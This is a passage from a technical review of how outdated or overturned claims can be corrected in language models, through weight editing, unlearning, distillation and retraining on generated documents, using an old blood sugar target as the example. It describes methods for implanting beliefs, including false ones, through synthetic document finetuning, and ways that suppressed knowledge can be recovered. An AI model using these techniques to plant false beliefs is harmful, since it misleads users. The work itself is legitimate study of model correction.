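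Liu and colleagues found that after about 2,000 sequential edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B lost the edited facts and much of its general language ability. Inserting 10,000 facts in one batch caused neither loss. Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit remained stable over a long sequence of edits on a related model, though they note that it is sensitive to its settings and to the choice of model.

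Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift. If the editing method doesn't account for earlier edits, the upper limit on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it is designed to preserve them, the limit grows with the logarithm of that number, and with batch editing it doesn't grow. These are worst cases, so they show why collapse is possible but don't prove that drift caused it.

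In a complementary explanation, Ren and colleagues point out that a model's activations vary widely in some directions and barely in others, so even a small change in a direction that barely varies can exceed the normal variation there. Larger distortions of this kind were associated with worse performance for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to keep a running summary of all past edits, so that each new edit gives the same weights as redoing every edit in a single batch, apart from rounding errors. Someone with a few hundred corrections can get the same result by keeping the original weights and reapplying the whole list whenever it changes, which also makes it easy to withdraw a correction that turns out to be wrong. The alternative, attempted in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), is to remove one edit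 from a model that contains many. Even edits made in a single batch can fail. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 1,000 facts this way, fewer than 30% of the edited model's free-form answers were correct.

*HiEdit* (2026) chooses which layers to change for each fact. In its published examples, the model still answered correctly on both early and recent edits after 20,000 changes, while competing methods often produced gibberish or lost the early edits. These examples are weak evidence because the method's developers chose them, and the free-answer tests show why independent testing matters.

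### Consequences that don't follow

Changing which city a model treats as the capital of Y should also change its answer to "In which city does Y's parliament probably sit?" Two early benchmarks, MQuAKE (2023) and RippleEdits (2024), tested for such effects. MQuAKE consists of questions that require a chain of facts, at least one of them edited, while RippleEdits tests facts related to the edited one. Both showed that edited models often give the new answer but don't change their answers to questions that depend on it.

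Ren and colleagues found the same with newer methods. They made a long series of edits to a small DeepSeek reasoning model and asked it four kinds of questions. SCR, included for comparison, is a form of retrieval override. It leaves the weights unchanged, stores each update as text, and adds the relevant updates to the model's input.

| Method | Edited fact | Reworded question | Consequences | Unrelated facts |
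|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

AlphaEdit taught the model nearly half of the new facts but barely improved its answers about their consequences. The model's score on unrelated facts fell from 15.5 to 8.0, so it lost about half of the little it knew. SCR did far better on consequences, probably because a model can reason more easily from a sentence in its input than from an altered weight. But SCR slows every answer, because it adds a search and a longer input to read, while editing the weights adds no delay.

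Real corrections are also more complicated than one subject and one object. Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit performed much worse when editing descriptions of events, which involve several people and details, than when editing simple facts. A guideline recommendation has a population, a threshold and exceptions, so it is more like an event than a simple fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle".

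### Which other beliefs should change

A deeper problem is that people may disagree about what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) set out twelve objections of this kind in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They point out that editing a model is a case of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a theory.

An edit to one fact may not determine which other beliefs should change. Suppose an editor changes a model's weights so that it treats Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. How much a new fact should change other beliefs also depends on what the model already believed. An edit usually comes without a source or evidence, whereas a person who hears that the target for blood sugar has changed can ask which trial showed it and how large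 that trial was.

A language model may not have a single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from many authors and may reproduce different authors' views in different contexts, so an edit could change one of those views and leave the others.

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world so that they would know the right answers. They generated text about people and places in which some facts made others more likely, so that where someone studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a small model on this text, edited it with a small, targeted form of further training, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities it should assign after each edit.

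The edited model gave the new fact every time, but when that fact should have changed a related answer, it got that answer right only 1% of the time. After an edit changed the university where a woman had studied, the model still gave her old occupation. It did not even reliably accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it. The model had only 83 million weights and was poor at logic before any editing, so a larger one might do better. But the experiment defined the right answers, so the lack of a defined answer can't explain the failures.

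Hase and colleagues think developers should keep pursuing editing, because models need to learn new facts and people need to be able to control what models learn. They want better definitions and tests. They cite other critics who would rather update the documents a model consults. Ren and colleagues don't rule out editing under carefully limited conditions.

The objection is strongest for the invented facts that researchers often use as tests, such as moving the Space Needle to London, because nobody can look up what else would be true in that world. With a real reversal, experts can often find out what else changed, and the dependent claims listed in a correction record cover at least some of it. The developer can then edit or test each of those claims separately. This makes the problem easier but doesn't solve it, since experts also disagree about how far a trial's result extends. Corrective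 retraining has an advantage here because its documents can include the evidence and many of the consequences along with the new claim.

Hase and colleagues also note that most benchmarks change a true answer to a false one, although correcting a model requires the opposite. They cite earlier work showing that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistaken belief. High scores on these benchmarks may therefore overstate how well a method would remove an overturned claim.

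### Whether the old answer is still there

The best evidence suggests that ROME and MEMIT override the old answer without erasing it. Holmov and colleagues edited thousands of facts in three small models, then searched for weights in the edited layers that every edit depended on. They used some of the edits to learn a single set of weights to zero out, then tested it on other edits. Zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of the test cases.

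The pattern had never been exposed to those facts, so the rest of the model must still have contained the original answers. Holmov and colleagues found that an edit sends an unusually strong signal to the later layers, whose attention parts then concentrate on it and drown out the old fact. When they blocked the same weights during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. If the old fact is still there, that helps explain why its consequences also persist.

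Changing only the model's input can also bring back the old answer. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, did this for 80% of previously unseen edited facts. They tested five editing methods, including AlphaEdit, on three models. They optimised the input for this purpose, so the figure reflects what the models retained, not how often an ordinary user would see the old answer.

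Ordinary text in the prompt can also bring back the old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited the name of the American president in a model, then placed the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt. The model went back to the old name. Across a set of such cases, edits made with AlphaEdit reverted 73% of the time when the prompt included an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, and 35% of the time when it included a question that mentioned the old answer. The figures for ROME were 55% and 38%. Xie and colleagues had chosen cases in which edits tended to revert, so the rates in normal use would be lower.

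An edited model that passes other tests may still fail when the old claim appears in the prompt. This is a particular concern in medicine, where the old claim is often in the patient's file. For example, a doctor might paste in a 2006 hospital protocol with the old blood glucose target of "80 to 110" and ask for insulin orders. Testers should include prompts like this.

Further training can also remove an edit, and developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning removed some edits, and that retraining all the weights removed many more than lighter methods did. It suggests that AlphaEdit may be especially vulnerable, because later training can overwrite the little-used directions where its edits are stored. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), GPT-2 XL kept fewer of its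 edited facts than of the facts from its original training. When an edit disappears, the old answer doesn't always return, but it is the obvious candidate if the edit never removed it from the weights. Developers should repeat the tests after every later round of training.

Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and from edits that replaced true facts with false ones. No comparable experiment has followed an overturned medical claim in a leading model.

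### Editing medical knowledge

Medical benchmarks for editing are recent. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) builds one from two sets of medical exam questions. It removes the questions a model already answers correctly, edits in the missing knowledge and tests the model again. It also compares three kinds of text that an editor could insert. *MedMKEB* (2025) does something similar for models that read medical images as well as text, with edits that experts have checked. It concludes that medicine needs specialised methods.

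These benchmarks mostly test whether an editing method can fix a wrong answer, whatever caused it. A model may miss an exam question because it never learned the subject, so there may be no old claim to displace. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the problem of replacing outdated knowledge because it uses cancer guidelines from before and after an update. The paper warns that a model may support an outdated treatment with evidence that was valid under earlier standards, which makes the error harder to notice.

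A guideline, such as the one for tight glucose control, fits the format poorly. The obvious edit has "critically ill adults" as its subject, "target blood sugar" as its relation and "140 to 180 mg/dL" as its new object. But a request for insulin orders may mention only a ventilated patient with pneumonia. That phrase has a different key, so the edit will apply only to the extent that the two keys overlap.

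Exceptions are harder still because the general rule and the lower range for some heart surgery patients have similar keys but need different values. Suppose the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) need the values (0, 1) and (1, 0). In two dimensions, only one matrix satisfies both, and it sends the unrelated key (0, 1) to (10, −10). To separate the two cases, the editor has to make the layer extremely sensitive to the small difference between their keys. MEMIT would avoid such a large change by compromising, which would leave both rules slightly wrong. A real layer has more dimensions to work with, but the closer an exception's key is to its rule's key, the more an exact edit disturbs everything else.

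An edit may also damage the model's knowledge of what was recommended in the past. ROME averages over random openings so that the new answer will appear whatever text comes first. That helps with ordinary questions, but it could also mean that the model no longer gives the range that critical care organisations promoted in 2005, even when the prompt begins with "In 2005".

The corrected EU directive is a better candidate, because the correction changed one record-keeping period from one year to two and there are no exceptions to preserve. Even so, the editor would have to make sure the model could still report the original wording.

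## Removing the old claim by unlearning

Knowledge editing often leaves the old answer in the model alongside the new one. Unlearning instead trains the model to stop producing the old answer. That suits material that should disappear, but people still need an overturned claim as history, and they need something in its place. In the closest test so far, on claims from scientific papers, unlearning made models less likely to give the old answer to the questions used in training, but usually had much less effect on other questions about the same claims.

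### What unlearning was built for

Developers wanted a way to remove private, copyrighted or hazardous material from a trained model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives social security numbers, the Harry Potter novels and help with biological weapons as examples. Privacy laws in Europe and California let people demand deletion of their data, and retraining a large model from scratch after each request would cost too much.

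Researchers call the material to remove the forget set and the material to keep the retain set. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. On small benchmarks, researchers also train this second model and compare the two.

Making a model behave as if it had never read a claim is the wrong ideal for overturned knowledge, because a model that had never read about tight glucose control couldn't report the history of the practice. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) raises a similar objection for questions tied to a date. Such questions require a model to hold knowledge back in some contexts and use it in others, whereas unlearning aims to erase it permanently.

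### Training in reverse

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. It adjusts the weights to make the answers in the forget set less likely, by minimising

L = average of ln p

where p is the probability the model gives to an old answer. This quantity has no lower limit, so training never reaches a point where it is finished. The push also gets stronger as the answer gets rarer. For an answer of one token, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p. That is 0.1 when the model gives the answer a probability of 90%, and 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.9%. Training therefore pushes about ten times as hard once the old answer has almost gone, and the same weights serve other answers. Zhang and colleagues found that general ability quickly dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

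Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to counter the damage. It minimises

−(penalty on the forget set) + λ × (penalty on the retain set)

where λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting part. Its loss is

L = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the answer and β is a setting. This loss can't fall below zero. Its push equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

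w = 2p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1. If β is 1 and the probability falls from 90% to 0.9%, w drops to about 0.02. The push shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02, whereas gradient ascent would have raised it to 0.99. A smaller β reduces w much less, to only 0.77 when β is 0.1, and as β approaches zero the method turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple classifier the weights drift in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

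Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses only the rejected answer. In a correction, the preferred answer would be the current claim, so NPO doesn't train the model on it.

### Disrupting internal representations

Other methods interfere with how the model processes the forget set. The best known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes the RMU loss as the sum of two squared distances. The first is between the model's activations on forget text, at chosen layers, and a random direction. The second is between its activations on retain text and the original model's. Training reduces both, so later layers receive something close to noise when the text concerns the subject to be forgotten, and normal activations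 otherwise.

Unlearning should work best when the whole subject is unwanted. An old insulin protocol and a report of the NICE-SUGAR trial have nearly the same subject and vocabulary, so a change that disrupts the model's knowledge of one is likely to disrupt its knowledge of the other.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and block material while the model is answering. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that these methods preserve general ability but may only suppress the output.

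### How researchers score unlearning

The standard benchmark, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers train a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Model utility measures what the model can still do. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's answers with those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors. A value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting, but it means only that the test detected no clear difference, which is more likely on the 1% task because it has only 40 questions. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested at 10%, only NPO with a retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility.

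*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on the same tests. It combines scores for forgetting, privacy and utility using the harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison, came first with 0.53. Plain NPO scored 0.15 and gradient difference 0.009.

That ranking is of little use for a correction because it includes the privacy score, which reflects whether somebody can tell that a text was in the training data. That doesn't matter for an old hospital protocol. If the harmonic mean includes only forgetting and utility, gradient difference moves from last place to first with 0.87, and SimNPO falls to sixth with 0.48. But gradient difference isn't a clear winner, because it scored 0.97 for forgetting, while a model that had never seen the material scored 0.31. It may be avoiding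 answers that such a model could have guessed. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes can give very different results.

They also tested how well the measures could distinguish 30 models that had learned the material from 30 that hadn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, word overlap with the right answer scored 0.79. Extraction strength, which is based on how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest, scored 0.92 and was the most reliable measure overall. Neither measure would show whether a model writes safe insulin orders.

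### Forget and retain sets for tight glucose control

For tight glucose control, the forget set would contain texts that recommend 80 to 110 mg/dL as current practice. Many true statements use the same words and numbers, and the retain set has to protect them.

| Text | Set |
|---|---|
| A 2004 hospital protocol telling nurses to keep blood sugar at 80 to 110 | Forget |
| A question about the usual target in intensive care, answered with 80 to 110 | Forget |
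| NICE-SUGAR found more deaths with a target of 81 to 108 | Retain |
| The Leuven trial found fewer deaths with 80 to 110 | Retain |
| Critical care organisations promoted tight control in 2005 | Retain |
| A healthy person's blood sugar before breakfast is roughly 80 to 110 | Retain |
| Some heart surgery patients may have a target of about 110 to 140 | Retain |

Training would make "110" less likely after some mentions of insulin and critically ill adults and more likely after others. *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts* (2025) describes the same conflict between removing old knowledge and adding new knowledge. When the old and new knowledge share concepts, their training signals can change the weights in opposite directions.

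Most of the 2004 protocol is also still correct, such as its instructions for measuring blood sugar. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, criticise existing methods for penalising whole responses without identifying the knowledge to remove, and propose targeting the link between a question and its answer. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that removing one piece of knowledge from a longer text is hard, but that unlearning works better if the model learned the material from paraphrases. Tight control is described in many wordings, which should make it easier to unlearn, but mostly inside long articles, which should make it harder.

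The best medical evidence on collateral damage comes from patient records. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) taught a model 8,820 patient notes and then tried to make it forget some of the patients. When the forgotten patients shared a disease, gradient difference and a related method scored 0.90 to 0.97 for forgetting, but the score on the remaining patients fell from nearly 1 to between 0.4 and 0.7. When the patients were chosen at random, the related method appeared to forget because it repeated the same token over and over. RMU and SimNPO did little damage in that test because they hardly forgot anything. Removing an overturned recommendation presents a similar obstacle, since the unwanted facts share most of their content with facts worth keeping.

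### What the model says instead

Suppose a model answers a question about the target with these probabilities, invented for the example:

| Answer | Before unlearning | After removing the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 110 | 80% | 0% |
| 70 to 100 | 6% | 30% |
| 140 to 180 | 5% | 25% |
| 100 to 140 | 5% | 25% |
| Not sure | 4% | 20% |

If training lowers only the old answer's score, the other answers keep the same proportions relative to each other, and each becomes five times as likely. The most likely answer is then a lower and more dangerous target than the one the developer removed.

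On TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning facts about invented authors, replacing the old answer with a made-up one would count as a success. When Zhang and colleagues asked about authors the model was meant to forget, the model trained with their best method gave fluent, wrong answers in the same form as the right ones. This is harmless for an invented author, but an insulin order with a made-up blood sugar target could kill someone.

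Training the model to answer "I don't know" is safer, but it leaves the doctor without a target, and Zhang and colleagues found that such models also claimed not to know the answers to common-sense questions. Refusal can also hide incomplete forgetting. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) trained models that read images as well as text, using one component to suppress knowledge and another to teach refusal. Models trained without the suppression component still refused reliably, but forced-choice questions showed that they had forgotten less. Removing the refusal component instead produced models that lost the knowledge but had not learned how to respond.

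Some methods therefore supply the new answer as well. An early one, *Forgetting before Learning* (2023), first trains the model to forget the old fact and then teaches it the new one. *CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) does both at once. It calculates the change an editing method would make to insert the new fact and the change it would make to reinforce the old one, then subtracts a small part of the second from the first. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 with the editing method PMET, this raised success on reworded questions from 79.2% to 83.6%, but the score for leaving other facts alone fell from 75.3% to 73.3%. With MEMIT, another editing method, the overall score on the same model stayed at 78.2.

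These gains are small, and most come from a test that replaces true facts with false ones. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be undesirable to remove an old fact that describes how things used to be.

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on newly written text instead of pushing probabilities down, which disrupts the words that follow. This makes unlearning nearly the same as corrective retraining. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem with different targets, a corrected fact for editing and a neutral answer for unlearning. It compares an editing method, AlphaEdit, with an unlearning method, ReLearn, on 13 models, using the updated fact as ReLearn's retain set. Editing tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond the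 fact it targeted. When many claims depend on the overturned one, this failure to spread leaves the old conclusions in place.

### Tests on outdated knowledge

Few studies have applied unlearning to outdated knowledge. The one closest to overturned claims is *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* by Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), who extracted claims from papers in the OLMo training data, including 141 claims from 91 papers that journals later retracted. They generated several questions about each claim and divided them into two sets. They then made the model unlearn one set and tested it on both. If this removed the claim, scores on both sets should have fallen.

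The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B, NPO with retain set | 62.8% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
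| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO with retain set | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

Gradient difference halved OLMo's score on the questions it trained on but lowered its score on the other set by only six points. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings without removing the claim. NPO on Llama is an exception, because forgetting spread to the other questions. But the model also lost much other knowledge. Its MMLU score fell by almost 14 points, and its score on earlier research cited by the papers fell from 83.7% to 66.2%.

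Paul and colleagues suggest that claims are harder to remove when they are deeply rooted in the training data. If so, the claim for tight control should be harder to remove than a claim from one recent paper, because years of guidelines and protocols repeated it. Their benchmark scores only whether the old answer disappears, and a retracted claim often has no replacement to test.

Programming libraries withdraw old functions, known as deprecated APIs, and recommend newer ones, but models keep writing the old ones. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried eight methods on three small coding models, using more than 7,000 cases in which a model had produced a deprecated function. Gradient difference gave the best balance between suppressing the old functions and preserving other behaviour. Gradient ascent and SimNPO suppressed them strongly but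 did more harm to other behaviour, and NPO did less harm but left more of them in use.

Unlearning works better for code than for medicine, because a programmer can often solve a problem in several ways. In one example, of five completions of the same code, one used a deprecated function, one used the official replacement and three took other approaches. Forcing the replacement would have discarded those three. A doctor's question about a blood sugar target has far fewer acceptable answers. Even for code, *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) promotes the valid replacement while suppressing the old function, and reports more use of the replacement with a minor loss of general coding ability.

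Liu and colleagues also found that functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were considerably harder to forget, probably because the training data contained less code using the replacements and no warnings about the old versions. The old 3SUM hypothesis could be similarly hard to remove from a model with a mid-2026 cutoff, since every text about 3SUM in its training data treats that hypothesis as standard.

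### Hidden or removed

A model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for this by training unlearned models further on material that did not reveal the tested facts. For facts from the original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same further training. For facts they had added by fine-tuning, the figure was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make forgetting look more durable than it would be for an old medical claim.

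Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often store weights with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and this rounding can cancel the small changes that unlearning made. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), unlearned models compressed to 4 bits tended to recover the forgotten material, while 8-bit versions behaved much like the uncompressed ones.

More recent work helps explain the problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning mainly changes the dominant components of a model's representations and leaves the minor ones unchanged. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless, separate data can bring back forgotten content, and attributes this to syntax. If similar sentence structure is enough to do this, training a model on current protocols for other treatments could revive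 an old insulin protocol written in the same style, though nobody has tested that case.

The old claim can also survive in related knowledge. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) cites evidence that erased facts persist through paraphrases and logical associations. A model that no longer states the target might still work it out from a quality score that rewards readings of 80 to 110. Unlearning in one language can also leave the claim in others. In *Learn and Unlearn* (2024), unlearning in English removed 90% of false answers to English questions when the false information came from texts in another language, but early in the process it removed only 55% when the questions were in that language.

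*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports four attempts to recover the suppressed knowledge, all of which failed. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from the same year, still classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, meaning that they change the output but may leave the knowledge in place.

### Distillation and filtering

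Distillation is training one model, the student, to copy another model's outputs. Lee and colleagues used it to find out why forgotten abilities return easily. They trained small models on English and Korean, planning to remove the Korean, and a comparison model on English only. They then trained a bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs almost matched. When training on Korean resumed, the bilingual model regained the language quickly. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's weights had kept the ability even though its outputs no longer showed it.

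The remedy is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a fresh network. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

where β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. On a more realistic test with a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, it cost 4.88% on MMLU and had no clear advantage over rival methods. Lee and colleagues think they distilled that model for too short a time.

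These experiments removed whole languages and types of arithmetic rather than one specific claim. A student model also copies its teacher's remaining behavior, so if a teacher that has been through unlearning answers direct questions correctly but still writes the old target into insulin orders, the student will probably learn to do the same.

Filtering keeps unwanted material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data to keep out hazardous knowledge. Its strongest filter, a blocklist, removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage.

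A blocklist for tight glucose control would discard the NICE-SUGAR report along with the old protocols. A better filter would have to distinguish documents that recommend the old target from those that report it as history or argue against it. Even then, filtering only helps before a model is trained, and few organisations would train a new one to correct a single recommendation.

### Whether it matters that the old claim can return

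For hazardous knowledge, an unlearning method fails if a determined person can recover the material. An old blood sugar target doesn't need to be kept secret, so correcting it doesn't require full removal from the weights, the standard Deeb and Roger propose. Full removal would also conflict with keeping the history of the target.

The claim could return by accident. A hospital might fine-tune a corrected model on its own records, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, without noticing that the old target has reappeared in insulin orders. As with edits, the developer should repeat the tests after every such change. A developer who already plans to distil a model could unlearn the claim first at little extra cost, but distillation is too expensive to do for one correction.

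Permanent removal would also make a correction harder to reverse if the evidence changed again. For most reversals, it is better to leave the old claim in the weights as history and train the model to prefer the current one. The case for unlearning is stronger when nothing replaces the old claim, as with the 75 recommendations in ChronoEvo that guideline writers dropped. Even then, users who ask about a dropped recommendation are better served by learning that it was withdrawn, and a model with no knowledge of the recommendation couldn't give that answer.

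## Retraining the model on corrected material

Corrective retraining teaches a model the current claim, which unlearning doesn't reliably do, and can preserve the old claim as something people once believed. In experiments, training on thousands of generated documents changed how models used a claim much more thoroughly than knowledge editing did. Training on a few dozen questions and answers often taught them only to repeat a sentence. Both unlearning and retraining can damage correct knowledge.

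### Four ways to retrain

The most resource-intensive option is to train a new model from scratch on newer data. Only a developer can do this, and nobody would do it for one correction. The new model may still learn the old claim, because newer training data still includes most of the older articles and protocols.

Continued pretraining resumes a finished model's next-token training on newer text, such as a recent web crawl. Fine-tuning on questions and answers needs much less material. Companies such as OpenAI have sold fine-tuning as a service, so a hospital could retrain a model without access to its weights.

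In fine-tuning on generated documents, a second model writes thousands of protocols, articles and textbook pages that treat the current claim as established. The model being corrected then trains on them as if they were ordinary text. This takes more computing than training on a few dozen questions, but usually far less than continued pretraining.

### Continued pretraining

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued training six models on text from after their cutoffs, then tested them on news questions and general benchmarks. Its results are more encouraging than those of earlier research, which mostly assumed that the new data had nothing in common with the old. New web pages repeat much of what older ones contained, so training on them also reinforces what the model already knows.

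Narrower material gave worse results. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained two Llama models repeatedly on updated Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. The larger model's factual recall fluctuated around its starting level, and the smaller one gained some facts and then lost them. Accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped immediately under every training strategy except one that used pretraining to keep the model close to its earlier state.

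*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift away from the original training text, not to learning new facts as such. This explanation fits both results. The remedy is replay, which means mixing in text like the original, and the model can write that text itself. Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a similar recipe that worked with 10 billion weights. It combines a small amount of replay with raising the learning rate again at the start of the new training.

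Replay can bring back an overturned claim, because either the older text or the text that the model writes may contain it. Developers should therefore filter the replay material. A crude keyword filter is good enough here. It also removes reports of the NICE-SUGAR trial, but the new documents describe that trial accurately.

### Questions and answers

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the commercial fine-tuning services of OpenAI and Google. They trained five models on recent news, fictional people, revised medical guidelines and renamed programming functions. For the medical test, they collected 125 guideline changes and, for each model, chose 50 that it did not already follow. They trained the model on direct questions about the new advice up to 20 times, then tested it on patient cases that depended on that advice.

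| Model | Guideline question used in training | Patient case | Reworded news question | Code with a renamed function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% | 0% | 2% |

Across all five models, accuracy on reworded questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for replaced facts, including the patient cases. The Gemini models lower both averages because they hardly learned even the training questions. Without them, the figures are about 61% and 25%. Renamed functions account for much of the remaining gap, since the OpenAI models averaged 40% on patient cases and only 10% on code.

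A retrained model can state a corrected claim and still fail to apply it. In one example, the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for adults without other illnesses. After training, GPT-4o gave 75 when asked for the age threshold, but when asked about a healthy woman of 72, it answered that the vaccine was recommended from 60.

The models also applied facts to the wrong dates. After learning the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024, they gave the same temperature for the same day in a future year. A model trained only on "What is the target?" and "140 to 180" might similarly give that range when asked about the target in 2005.

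These scores are rough. With 50 patient cases per model, chance alone could move a result by about 14 points. Some cases allowed a yes-or-no answer, and the published results include no scores from before training, so the models might have gotten some answers right without the training.

Later work suggests that the training material was a large part of the problem. *From Style to Facts* fine-tuned the same Gemini 1.5 family on many kinds of data and found that questions and answers generalised much better than articles, and that numbers could be harder to retain than categories. *PASTA* (2026) used paraphrases and self-training to raise a model's accuracy on unfamiliar facts from 0.02 to as much as 0.82. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by fine-tuning them on synthetic conversations. None of these studies repeats the guideline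 test, so the poor medical scores are best treated as evidence about 2024 models trained on short lists of questions.

### Generating the documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the document method step by step. Applied to tight glucose control, it would work like this:

1. Describe a world in which the current claim holds. A few paragraphs would explain the target of 140 to 180 mg/dL, the evidence, the exceptions and the consequences for hospitals. The correction record already contains most of this.
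2. Break the description into key facts, such as the starting threshold of 180.
3. For each fact, have a model list kinds of documents that might mention it, such as nursing protocols, lecture notes and purchasing reports.
4. Turn each kind into several specific ideas, then write multiple documents for each idea.
5. Have a model criticise and revise every document to remove errors and contradictions.
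6. Fine-tune the model on the collection and test it.

Wang and colleagues usually trained on about 40,000 documents. They tested the models with multiple-choice and open questions. In the strictest test, the model read descriptions of the true and false versions and judged which was more likely.

They also examined the model's activations. They recorded these for statements known to be true and known to be false, and computed

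d = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

For a new statement with activations h, the product d · h is higher the more h resembles the activations of the true statements. After training, this probe tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

Their experiments support using generated text for real updates. When they trained models on true news from after the training cutoff, the models learned about as much from synthetic documents as from real articles with the same number of tokens. Generated text can therefore help when a guideline is new and few people have written about it.

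At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents amount to about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues estimate that writing them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, costs about $80 per claim, not counting the training. Plausible claims needed less text. Models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### How deeply a model adopts a claim

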